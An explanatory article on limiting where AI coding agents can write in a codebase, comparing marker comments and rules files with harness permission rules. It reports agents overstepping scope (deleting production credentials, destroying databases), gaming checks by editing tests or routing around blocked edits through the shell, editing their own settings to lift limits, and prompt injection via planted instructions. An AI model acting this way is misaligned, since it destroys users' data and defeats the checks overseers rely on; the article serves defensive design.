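# Restricting where an AI coding agent can write in a codebase

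## What it means to limit where a coding agent can write

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by reading files, editing them and running commands, step by step, until it finishes a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Users usually want some parts of the codebase to stay unchanged, such as the tests or the file that controls deployment. They can write instructions asking the agent not to change those parts, or they can set up software that blocks the changes. Both count as restricting where the agent can write, and people disagree about which to rely on and when to apply it.

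### How an agent changes code

The model only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describes the loop step by step. Software around the model sends it a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request such as "edit this file" or "run this command". The software parses the request, carries it out, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps.

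That surrounding software is the harness. In Anthropic's usage, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. For a request like "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a typical run: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model can request a change to any file, but nothing on the disk changes until a program acts on the request, so the harness can refuse a step.

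Changes reach a codebase by three routes: the edit tool, shell commands, and commits or pushes.

When the agent uses the edit tool, the harness receives a file path and new text and writes the file itself, so it has the path before the file changes.

When an agent runs a shell command, the harness starts another program, which may start child processes. The command need not name the files that will change, so a one-word command that runs the project's code formatter can rewrite forty of them. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont points out that the file tools and the shell both lead to the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Claude Code snapshots a file before each edit so that the user can undo it, but according to Anthropic, undoing does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the model had already used the editing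 tools on that file in the same conversation. When Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to record everything an agent did in *Overeager Coding Agents*, they needed one recorder for the shell and another for the harness's internal events, because calls to the edit tool never pass through the shell.

A commit records the current state of files in the history kept by Git, the usual version-control program, and a push copies commits to a shared server. An agent normally does both through the shell, but they are treated separately from other shell commands here because a push changes the copy that colleagues work from and that other machines may build and deploy. Anthropic notes that its checkpoints, which are local snapshots, cannot cover actions on remote systems, so they cannot undo a push. A course slide from UT Austin shows a sample configuration for Claude Code that lets the harmless `git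 status` run freely but always requires approval for `git push`.

### What people want to protect

Consider a small repository for a billing system. The agent's task is to make a failing invoice test pass by editing `src/invoice.py` only.

| Part of the repository | What it holds | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| `src/invoice.py` | The code that computes an invoice total, including the bug | Read and write |
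| `src/rates.py` | Several functions, among them the protected function `tax_rate()` | Read |
| `tests/test_invoice.py` | The expected totals | Read and run |
| `.git` | Git's history and settings | Read at most |
| CI file | The checks that a continuous-integration server runs on every push | Nothing |

Suppose the bug is that `src/invoice.py` adds the tax rate to the net amount instead of the tax. For a net amount of 100.00 and a rate of 0.20, it returns 100.20, but the test expects 120.00. The right fix is one line. But if someone changes `tax_rate()` to return 20, the test also passes, because 100 plus 20 is 120. An invoice for 50.00 then comes to 70.00 instead of 60.00, and this test does not catch it. Editing the expected total in the test file would also make the test pass, and deleting the test from the CI file would make the checks on the server pass.

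The example includes both kinds of thing that people protect, paths and regions. `tests/test_invoice.py` is a protected path, a whole file that the agent may not change without separate approval. `tax_rate()` is a protected region, a part of a file that must not change even though the agent may need to edit the rest of `src/rates.py` for other tasks. Regions are harder to protect because the usual file controls work on paths.

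Different parts of a codebase need protection for different reasons. Tests matter because they often determine when the agent stops. Anthropic recommends giving the model a check it can run, so that it keeps working until the check passes. If the agent can also rewrite the check, a pass is only weak evidence that the code works. Build and deployment settings matter because they determine what runs on other people's machines. A sample profile in OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Permissions*, makes the working directory writable but keeps the settings in `.devcontainer` read-only and denies access to `.env` files, where developers tend to keep passwords and keys. Code like `tax_rate()` may be short and easy to edit, but it matters because an error in it affects every customer.

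The agent's own configuration is a special case, because an agent that is barred from editing the tests could lift that restriction if it could edit the settings file that imposes it. OpenAI says that Codex's standard workspace profile keeps the directory `.codex` read-only unless the user overrides this, and Anthropic lists `.git` and `.claude` among Claude Code's protected paths. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the same problem using a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could get at a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change the list of who has access, whether he may change the rule about who may change that list, and so on up.

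### Advisory and enforced limits

An advisory limit exists only as text that the model reads. Examples include the instruction "by editing `src/invoice.py` only", a marker comment above `tax_rate()` saying that nobody should change it, and a line in a rules file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which holds a project's standing instructions for agents. Whether the limit holds depends on what the model generates next. Pirch and colleagues describe the instruction files of general-purpose agents as suggestions that later text in the model's context can override. They did not study coding agents, but a rules file reaches a coding agent in the same way, as a message in the conversation.

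Training can partly close the gap, since a model trained "never to do X" will do X less often. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the resulting guarantee is still statistical, holding with a probability that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

An enforced limit is one that software applies regardless of what the model does. It can be a permission rule in the harness that denies edits under `tests/`, an operating-system sandbox that restricts where a process can write, or a check that rejects the finished change. When a permission rule denies an edit, the model receives a refusal and the file stays unchanged.

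An enforced limit can still be incomplete. A rule on the edit tool can work perfectly and still not affect a script that opens the same file. Enforcement also depends on somebody leaving it switched on. Claude Code has a mode that skips the permission prompts, even for writes to `.git` and `.claude`, and Anthropic advises using it only inside isolated environments. An advisory limit can fail anywhere, with some probability each time, while a gap in an enforced limit tends to be in the same place on every run until someone finds it and closes it.

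### Four causes of an unwanted write

How strong a limit has to be depends on what it is up against.

The simplest cause of a write outside the allowed area is a mistake. For example, an agent that means to tidy one file might run the formatter over all of `src/` and change `src/rates.py` too.

An overeager action is an action beyond what the user authorised, taken in the course of a harmless task. Qu and colleagues define it formally. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and let $R$ be a list of sensitive places such as stored keys. For an operation $op$:

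$$\text{Overeager}(op) \iff op \notin A \ \text{ and } \ (\text{writes}(op) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ or } \ \text{reads}(op) \cap R \neq \emptyset)$$

In words, the operation falls outside the authorised set, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. An intention that never leads to an action does not count. Nearly all the difficulty is in determining $A$, since users rarely write down what is off limits and the model has to infer it. In one test case, the user casually asks for a clean-up of a directory of five files, two of which are rubbish and one of which is the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. It would have passed a test of task completion, because it had done the clean-up. In the billing repository, the equivalent would be an agent that fixes the bug and then also edits `tax_rate()` to try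 to improve it, without being asked.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, classes this behaviour as neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense, which is roughly why older security tools have no category for it. It does not seem to be rare. *SNARE* (2026) reports it in 19.51% of benign tasks, over 10,000 runs that paired four agents with five models. The scenarios were there to elicit the behaviour, so the figure is no estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work. But there are cases from production as well. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backup, in 2026. (Both losses were of data, not source code. They show what an out-of-scope action can cost, and tell us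 less about how often agents edit forbidden files.)

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output to redirect the agent. A package that the billing system depends on might contain a hidden instruction to alter the CI file. Training models to ignore every instruction they read would make agents much less useful, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, much of an agent's usefulness lies in following such text. A tool's documentation, for example, is useful only if it changes what the agent does.

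The remaining cause is deliberate tampering, in which the agent makes a forbidden write to get the result. It may change the expected total in a test because that is easier than finding the bug, or try the shell after the edit tool blocks a write. "Deliberate" means that the agent's steps work around a limit that is in plain view. It need not imply anything about what goes on inside the model.

A control that deals with one of these may do little about the next. A refusal from the edit tool is often enough to handle a mistake, because the agent will probably try the right file next. An overeager action starts from a wrong guess about $A$, so a clearer statement of scope may prevent it. A statement of scope is a weak defense against planted instructions, because the model reads both as text and may follow either. An agent that looks for a way around the controls will find any route they leave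 open.

Security researchers made a similar distinction between preventing accidents and stopping deliberate violations decades ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, complained that the controls in commercial systems were built to contain accidents and errors because their designers had assumed a friendly environment. Saltzer and Schroeder excluded features that only prevent mistakes from their definition of protection. They did see one benefit in such features, which also applies to agents: once a simple barrier is in place, a breach is more likely to be deliberate than accidental. If a rule blocks the edit tool on `tests/` and the agent changes a test file through a script anyway, picking the wrong file becomes a much less convincing explanation.

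### Three ideas from computer security

Under least privilege, one of eight principles listed by Saltzer and Schroeder, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The right-hand column of the table is a least-privilege policy for the invoice task because it gives write access to only one file.

However, the policy suits only the current task. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can settle its permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that a user asks first to comment on an issue in a project tracker and then to summarise it. The agent needs write access to the comment box only for the first request. Likewise, if tomorrow's task in the billing repository is to update the tax rate, `tax_rate()` is the one thing the agent must be able to change.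 Somebody has to rewrite the policy for each task, or a program has to infer it from a request that is often vague.

Complete mediation, from the same list, requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they are wary of systems that remember the results of earlier checks to save time. For a coding agent, complete mediation means checking the edit tool, every process that a shell command starts, and every commit and push. Remembered approvals are a concern here too, because a user who tells the harness to stop asking about a command has approved only the command's text, and the code it runs may later change.

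The reference monitor is Anderson's idea of a single mechanism that does the checking. He was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Whenever any program refers to any other program, piece of data or device, the monitor compares the reference with a list of what that user may do. One can draw the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object; the table for the billing repository amounts to one row, turned on its side. Anderson set three requirements:

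- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He then showed that a real system, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer, did not meet these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. The supervisor was also unsuitable as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

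The same requirements are useful for evaluating controls on agents. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the core of an operating system, and tool calls to the requests that programs make of that core. A permission rule that checks only tool calls has the same problem as GCOS III, because child processes can write files without another check. A settings file that the agent can edit fails the requirement to resist tampering. Relying on the model to enforce its own limits fails the last requirement, because, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong.

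There are four main views on where to put the limit. The first would put it in the text the model reads, because that is the only place people can explain what they want left alone and why. The second would put it in the agent's own permission layer, where the harness can block a tool call before it runs. The third would put it in the operating system, which can apply a program's limits to every child process it starts. The fourth would let the agent write anything in its own copy of the codebase and apply the limit when the finished change is submitted for merging into the shared codebase.

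## The case for written limits: comments and rules files

A one-sentence instruction can protect a single function, whereas a control that works on paths must cover the whole file or none of it. For example, the instruction "Leave `tax_rate()` alone unless the task is to change the tax rate" still lets the agent edit the rest of `src/rates.py`.

People who favour written limits first cite this precision, since a comment can cover a single line. It can also include the reason for the limit, which helps the model with cases nobody listed, such as moving `tax_rate()` to another file. It takes up a few words of the model's context and needs no setup. It sits in the same file as the code, so anyone who copies the repository gets the comment too, whichever agent they use. The model can also read it before choosing what to change, whereas the harness refuses an edit only after the model has settled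 on it.

Written limits are also better suited to changing tasks. The sentence about `tax_rate()` already includes an exception for when the rate changes, whereas somebody would have to rewrite a least-privilege policy to add one.

The companies that build coding agents use written limits themselves. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found that nearly all of them instruct the model not to do more than the user asked. Mistral Vibe's prompt includes "Don't touch what wasn't asked", and Claude Code's forbids commits unless the user explicitly asks for one. A written instruction can refer to what the user asked for in the conversation much more easily than a rule about paths can.

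### The "DO NOT EDIT" header

Programmers were writing limits of this kind for each other long before coding agents existed. For example, a code generator is a program that writes source files from some other description. If someone corrects one of these files by hand, the generator overwrites the correction the next time it runs, so many generators put a warning at the top of each file.

The programming language Go has a formal version of the warning. According to Go's *generate* (2026), the documentation for the command that runs generators, a generated file should have a line matching this pattern:

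```
^// Code generated .* DO NOT EDIT\.$
```

The line must start with "// Code generated" and end with "DO NOT EDIT.", including the full stop, and the generator can put anything in between. It must come before the first text in the file that is neither a comment nor blank. According to the documentation, the line is meant to inform both "humans and machine tools".

The rule for where the warning line must appear changed several times. It originally allowed the line anywhere in the file, but the documentation later said "early in the file". Shuralyov (2019), in *cmd/go*, restored the original meaning because no program can test whether a line is "early". Go's *doc* proposal then moved the line to the top because a generator's source code contains the warning as text to print, which led tools to mistake the generator for generated code. A scan of a large collection of Go code found 2,350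 pieces of text that triggered this mistake and 2,272 that avoided it. The change would leave the line in the wrong place in 0.825% of generated files, which did not worry the proposer: "people will still see the comment, and only a few tools care."

So the header is a request that Go does not enforce. People follow it partly because the generator will overwrite their changes if they don't. `tax_rate()` isn't generated, so a wrong edit there stays until somebody notices errors in the invoices. The precedent therefore supports the form of a marker comment better than it supports relying on one.

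### Rules files

A rules file suits limits that apply across a whole project. The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md, which is plain Markdown with no required fields. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to the AGENTS.md website. A project can also put an AGENTS.md file in each subdirectory, and the one closest to the edited file takes precedence.

Addy Osmani's *Lesson 15*, a tutorial on the format, includes a sample section headed "Do Not Modify", which gives a reason or a condition for each path. The agent should leave `vendor/` alone because other people maintain that code. It may change `package-lock.json` only by running `npm install`. This second limit governs how the file changes, which is awkward to express as a yes-or-no permission on a path.

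Claude Code reads its own format, `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the harness collects these files from the working directory and the directories above it, joins them and sends them as a user message after the system prompt (the standing instructions from the agent's maker). Anthropic calls this "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, for anything that software must block. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined real commits and found that agents follow rules files more often than not.

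Text can give the reason for a rule, which is its chief advantage, but many rules files leave the reason out. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 74% of the directives in agents' rule files gave no reason. Reasons seem to help at least with upkeep. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), an agent pruned real context files either with or without notes recording the reasoning behind each instruction. With the notes, it cut the files to an average of 92.4 instructions instead of 104.7, and work done under the pruned files satisfied 44.2% of the constraints tested instead of 37.6%. The experiment was run only once, with language models as judges. It also tested how well an agent maintains rules, so it is only indirect evidence that a reason makes an agent more likely to respect a limit.

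### How a marker comment works

Take the failing invoice test again, with a marker comment above `tax_rate()`.

1. The agent runs the test and searches for the code involved. It opens `src/rates.py` to find out what `tax_rate()` returns.
2. The comment comes back with the rest of the file as the output of a tool, and nothing sets it apart from the code.
3. The comment now competes with the system prompt, the rules file, the user's request and the test failure for influence on the model's next step. It should make an edit to `tax_rate()` less likely and an edit to `src/invoice.py` more likely.
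4. If the model requests an edit to `tax_rate()` anyway, the harness carries it out. The edit tool does not look for marker comments unless someone adds a script that does, like the one in Understanding Data's *Edit-Locking Hand-Crafted Logic with Agent Hooks*, which checks the marked text against a stored fingerprint.

A comment only makes a forbidden edit less likely, and the remaining risk accumulates over many tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a comment reduces the chance of a forbidden edit to 1% per task. Over 200 independent tasks, the chance of at least one such edit is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

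How much weight the model gives the comment in step 3 depends partly on how the comment reaches it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) points out that a rules file reaches the model as an instruction, while everything in the code reaches it as tool output. Claude Code introduces the rules file with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot take over the agent.

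Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file conflicted with the existing code. For example, the rules file might call for `print` while all the existing code used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the rules file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own rules file, giving existing code precedence over documentation, and the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

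The result fits their explanation but does not show how strongly a marker comment influences an agent. The code in these projects showed a convention only by example, with no comment telling the agent what to do, and the experiment never tried putting the decisive sentence in the source code instead of the rules file. A comment phrased as a command might work better than an example alone. A practical approach is to use both a marker next to the code and a line in the rules file saying that agents must respect markers of that form.

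### A good and a poor comment for `tax_rate()`

A poor marker comment might look like this:

```python
# IMPORTANT!!! DO NOT TOUCH
def tax_rate():
    return 0.20
```

The capitals add emphasis but no information. A reader cannot tell whether the comment covers the next line, the function or the rest of the file, whether it still applies, or what to do if an invoice is wrong. An agent that sees a one-word fix for a failing test has little reason not to make it.

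A better one:

```python
# PROTECTED: do not edit tax_rate() unless the task is to change the tax rate.
# It returns a fraction (0.20 means 20%), and every invoice depends on it.
# Returning 20 will produce wrong totals, even if a test passes.
# If a total is wrong, fix the code that calls this function.
def tax_rate():
    return 0.20
```

This version specifies the region, the exception, the reason and the alternative. The third line matters most here because it rules out the mistake that this task makes likely.

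Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) offers some informal support for wording it that way. An agent kept trying to upgrade a project by editing version numbers by hand, which does not work. It used the right tool in one run out of five when the documentation included a tip recommending it, and in all five when the documentation warned that editing the version numbers alone would make the build fail. Microsoft's explanation is that the agent has a plan before it opens the page, and a suggestion gives it no reason to drop that plan. Ten runs on a single task cannot establish this, and the text was documentation rather than a comment in code. If the explanation is right, though, it also qualifies the claim that comments shape the plan. The agent reads a comment before it writes, but often after it has a first idea of what to write, so the person writing the comment has to explain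 what is wrong with that idea.

### Weaknesses built into the mechanism

Better wording cannot help if the comment never reaches the model. Agents often read long files in pieces, and a search may return only the matching lines. Putting the comment directly above `tax_rate()` helps, because an agent that reads the function will probably read the lines above it. Rules files have the same problem in another form. Claude Code loads the rules in a subdirectory only when the agent reads a file there, so a limit in `tests/CLAUDE.md` may be absent while the agent creates a new test file without opening an old one. Moving every limit to the main file avoids this but makes that file longer, and Anthropic recommends keeping it under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. (On that last point, McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no detectable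 difference between files of 25 and 500 lines, though he tested one very simple instruction.)

Text can also drop out of a long session, because when the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code then rereads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk, but it doesn't reload the rules in subdirectories until the agent next reads a file there. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation may disappear. If the summary doesn't mention a marker comment that the agent read earlier, the model has to open the file again to see it.

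An agent may become less likely to follow a written instruction during a session, even while the instruction is still there. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, McMillan found that each additional function the agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following the instruction. The decline was uneven, and he noticed it during the analysis rather than planning to test for it. His instruction was to add a short comment to every function, a step an agent can omit. Leaving code alone requires no action, so the figure may not apply to marker comments.

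Bulk commands, such as a formatter run over all of `src/`, bypass comments because they can change files the agent has never opened. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a general-purpose AI assistant, deals with this by forbidding the model to edit files in place through the shell. The model has to read each file with the assistant's own tool before editing it, because the software can track only what passes through its tools. But the ban is a written instruction too, and the agent at first got around the reading requirement by using shell commands to view files.

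The user's task can also conflict with a written limit. A request to tidy up everything in `src/` includes `tax_rate()`, at least if the agent reads it literally. The AGENTS.md website says that explicit user prompts override everything in the file, which is sensible if the user knows about the limit and wants an exception, but unhelpful if they have forgotten it. Repeating the request can make the problem worse. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) gave five models repeated refactoring requests on 60 codebases. All five kept editing when no further changes were needed, and they often reversed their own decisions to stop if the user kept asking. Those edits were unnecessary rather than forbidden, but an agent has to obey a marker comment under the same pressure.

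A rules file can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. In Xu and Wu's study, Codex rewrote existing modules to match the outdated rules file in 20 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. It is unclear how often rules go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of company repositories in which 73.8% of rules files never changed after the first commit, while *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study in which people had edited four in five sets of instructions. A comment above `tax_rate()` is less likely to go out of date, because whoever changes the function can see the comment.

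One weakness of comments is that the agent can delete them. In *Cursor deleted all the comments in my file*, the developer Ned C describes asking Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to clean up a file and losing a legal warning and several compliance notes. He then made a test file with 41 lines of comments and gave the same request three times. About 20% of the comments survived. After he added a rule to preserve comments, all 41 survived in each of three runs. This is a tiny test by someone who sells reviews of Cursor configurations, but it suggests that a rules file can protect the marker comments, even though both are only text.

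Other users report less success. In the forum thread *How to Keep AI from Removing Vital Commented Code During Development?*, one says that Cursor removes commented lines even when the prompt forbids it. In another, *How to prevent parts of my code being changed by the AI*, a user describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, repeatedly changing the same section and apologising each time. Several people in these forums ask for a way to lock part of a file. These anecdotes come from people with a complaint and don't show how often the problem occurs.

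The hardest weakness to remove is that a comment's authority is unclear, since it might come from the user's colleague or from a stranger who wrote a package that the project uses. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level, and Xu and Wu note that the Model Spec gives tool output no authority of its own. Strictly speaking, the comment above `tax_rate()` is therefore information about the code, so the model has to judge whether the user would want it obeyed, and has to use the same judgement to reject planted instructions.

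A line in the rules file can give comments beginning with "PROTECTED" the user's authority, but anyone who can add code to the repository can then write such a comment. If these comments can only forbid edits, the harm from a forged one is fairly limited. At worst, the agent leaves alone something it should fix, such as a back door. Rules files are a more attractive target because they can also contain instructions for the agent to carry out. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security foundation, warns that a malicious contribution, or the agent itself, can change these files and so steer all later work.

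### A sign with some software behind it

An experimental tool called donttouch tries to make written limits harder to miss. The user lists protected files by pattern, and the tool makes them read-only, installs Git hooks that block commits and pushes that change them, and adds rules to the configuration files of Claude, Cursor, Copilot and Codex.

Although two of these measures are software, the tool's website compares the result to a "sign and velvet rope", says that agents "can get around it", and says that the tool should not replace code review. These caveats seem right, since an agent usually runs under the user's own account and can change whatever that account can change, including a file's read-only setting. According to the website, the unlock command works only from outside the project directory. That would stop an agent only if something kept it inside the directory, and none of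 the three measures does, so the website overstates the protection when it says that agents inside the repository cannot bypass it. The tool also protects only whole files, so it could cover `src/rates.py` but not `tax_rate()` alone.

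## The case for permission rules in the agent's own software

People who favour permission rules want the harness to decide which files the model can edit. When the model asks to edit `tests/test_invoice.py`, the harness can check the path against a list the user wrote in advance and refuse the edit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code program makes this check, not the model, so the wording of the model's reply can't change the result.

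The harness can also give the model a reason for a refusal. If a user declines an edit in Claude Code and types a comment, the harness passes the comment to the model, which then continues working. For example, a user who sees a proposed change to `tax_rate()` can answer "fix the code that calls this function". The better marker comment gives the same advice, but the user's answer reaches the model right after it proposes the unwanted edit.

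### One edit request, from the model to the disk

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. Deny rules block a tool call, ask rules make the harness ask the user, and allow rules let the call run without a question. For the invoice task, the project's settings file might contain these:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Edit(/tests/**)", "Edit(/src/rates.py)", "Edit(/.github/**)"],
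    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Edit(/src/invoice.py)"]
  }
}
```

The leading slash stands for the project's own directory, and projects hosted on GitHub keep their CI files in `.github`. Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code checks a request. Suppose the model asks to edit `src/invoice.py`.

1. Claude Code runs any hooks that the user has set up for edits. A hook can block the edit after examining the new text as well as the path, so it could protect `tax_rate()` alone.
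2. It checks the deny rules. None matches. A request to edit `src/rates.py` would end here, even if a hook had approved it.
3. It checks the ask rules. None of them concerns edits.
4. It applies the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. Some modes approve the edit at this step. In Manual mode the request moves on.
5. It checks the allow rules. `Edit(/src/invoice.py)` matches, so the edit goes ahead.
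6. If no allow rule had matched, Claude Code would have asked the user.

When the edit tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the place that the check approved.

A deny rule matches before any allow rule, however general it is, so a user can't block all of `src/` and then allow one file in it. A deny list can contain its own exceptions, but they can't reopen a file inside a directory that a rule blocks as a whole. Claude Code also accepts a rule such as `Write(/tests/**)` but never checks file edits against it, so a user who picks the wrong tool name may wrongly think the tests are safe.

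The order of steps 4 and 5 has a less obvious consequence: an allow list does not limit anything by itself. It only saves the user from questions. What happens to a file that no rule mentions depends on the mode:

| Permission mode | Edit to a project file that no rule mentions | Write to `.claude/settings.json` |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| acceptEdits | Goes ahead | Asks the user |
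| auto | Goes ahead | A second model decides |
| dontAsk | Refuses | Refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. The dontAsk mode comes closest to least privilege because it refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. Combined with the settings above, it would let the edit tool change only `src/invoice.py`. In the other modes, the user has to think of every file that needs a deny rule.

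Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypassPermissions. The one exception involves mods, which are user-installed add-ons whose code can answer permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no organisation-managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login.

### Checking a path

Comparing a path with a list sounds trivial, but one file can have several paths. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, gives a short algorithm for the check, part of a system that adds permissions and review steps on top of existing harnesses. In outline, with one step added, it goes like this:

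```
check_write(path):
    p = normalise(path)           # work out "." and ".."
    if p still contains "..":     refuse
    q = resolve_links(p)          # added here
    if q is outside the allowed directories:   refuse
    otherwise:                    allow
```

Two dots in a path mean "go up one directory". If the agent may write only under `src/`, the check gives these results:

| Requested path | After normalising | Result |
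|---|---|---|
| `src/invoice.py` | `src/invoice.py` | Allow |
| `src/../tests/test_invoice.py` | `tests/test_invoice.py` | Refuse, outside `src/` |
| `../payroll/rates.py` | `../payroll/rates.py` | Refuse, leaves the project |

The middle row shows why the software has to normalise a path before checking it. The requested path begins with `src/`, so a check on the raw text would allow it. The comparison also has to match whole directory names, or a rule for `src` would also cover `src_old`.

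The added step handles symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to another location. If `src/shared` is a link to `tests`, a check of the path name alone would allow a write to `src/shared/test_invoice.py`, but the file would end up in `tests`. Madatha's pseudocode has no step for this. Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

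Madatha applies the path check to only one of five classes of agent, the "scribes", which write things like documentation and have no shell access. Agents that write code have a shell, and the function's first line exempts them. The function is therefore less useful for the invoice task than its name suggests, but the choice is reasonable. A scribe can write files only through the file tools, so the check covers everything it writes, while an agent with a shell could write files in other ways that the check would miss. In Madatha's tests the function refused disguised paths, but he says such tests show only that the code does what he wrote it to do, not that it helps in practice.

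A path rule also can't check what a change contains or why it was made. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. The classifier tended to count a rule as enforceable if it named a path or command that could be blocked, even when the rule applied only under certain conditions. A typical error was "Never commit secrets", which permission patterns can't enforce because they don't inspect file contents. The same problem would arise with "Leave `tax_rate()` alone unless the task is to change the tax rate". Permission rules can therefore back up some written limits, but most would have to stay as text or move to a hook.

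### Why the agent's own settings need protection

Claude Code's project rules are in a file inside the project, where the agent also edits files. If the agent could change that file freely, the rules would fail Anderson's tamper-resistance requirement.

Hook files are at least as sensitive. The harness runs hooks as shell commands, so an agent that can write a hook can get a command run later without requesting it through a tool call. Much of the rest of Anthropic's list of protected paths seems to be there for the same reason. It includes `.git`, which can hold scripts that Git runs; `.bashrc`, which runs when a shell opens; and the settings of several editors and package managers. Other programs act on these files after the agent writes them. The list also includes the directory where Claude saves the mods it writes for the user, which matters because a mod may be able to override a deny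 rule.

Allow rules can't pre-approve writes to protected paths. Claude Code checks for these paths before it reads the allow rules from its settings, so adding `Edit(.claude/**)` to the allow list has no effect.

A repository from someone else can also include settings that loosen the agent's permissions. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules at once, because they can only restrict the agent, but it doesn't apply the project's allow rules until the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the folder. An organisation can also deploy managed settings, whose permission rules neither the user nor the project can override.

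The built-in list protects the supporting files around the code and leaves the user to protect the code itself. It doesn't include `.github`, though, so the CI file in the billing repository needs its own deny rule. The tests need one too.

### Matching a command's text instead of its effect

A shell command can change files without naming them, so permission rules for the shell match the command's text, even though the user cares about what the command does to files.

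Claude Code tries to close the gap. It splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one. It ignores common wrappers, such as a program that sets a time limit on another command. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the rules for edits, and it does the same for a few familiar file commands. It doesn't assume a command is harmless when it can't fully parse it. But it recognises only a limited list of forms, which Anthropic keeps extending. For example, Claude Code began to check the files written by `tee`, an old and common Unix command, only in version 2.1.269.

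Even a complete list of forms would not help with programs that open files themselves, such as the code formatter, and Anthropic says its edit rules don't cover them. Tests are a harder problem because the test command executes `src/invoice.py`, which the agent has just edited, and that code can write to any file the user's account can. The harness would have to predict what a program will do by reading its code, and no method can do that for every program.

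Anthropic says that a shell rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The check on deletions is also limited. Claude Code looks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at critical places such as the home directory or the whole working directory, including commands inside nested commands and short inline scripts. No allow rule can approve a deletion that the check recognises, but Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands and doesn't replace an operating-system control such as a sandbox. Whatever approves other shell commands in the session can also approve a deletion that the check misses.

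How much this matters depends on the cause of the unwanted write. An agent that pushes by mistake will probably type `git push`, and the ask rule will catch it. The rule is weak against an agent that looks for another way to run the command, whether on its own or because of an injected instruction.

### Who should answer when the harness asks?

Rules can't settle every call in advance, and people disagree about whether the user or a second model should decide the rest.

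The user is the obvious choice to approve an agent's actions because they know what the task is for, but the number of questions makes this difficult. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that asking about every file write and shell command prevents people from starting a long task and walking away, and that some developers respond by turning the checks off altogether. Others stay and approve nearly everything. Backslash Security cites an approval rate of 93%, and Hyrax reports a later figure of 97% from Anthropic's data. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what an agent asks to do is probably fine.

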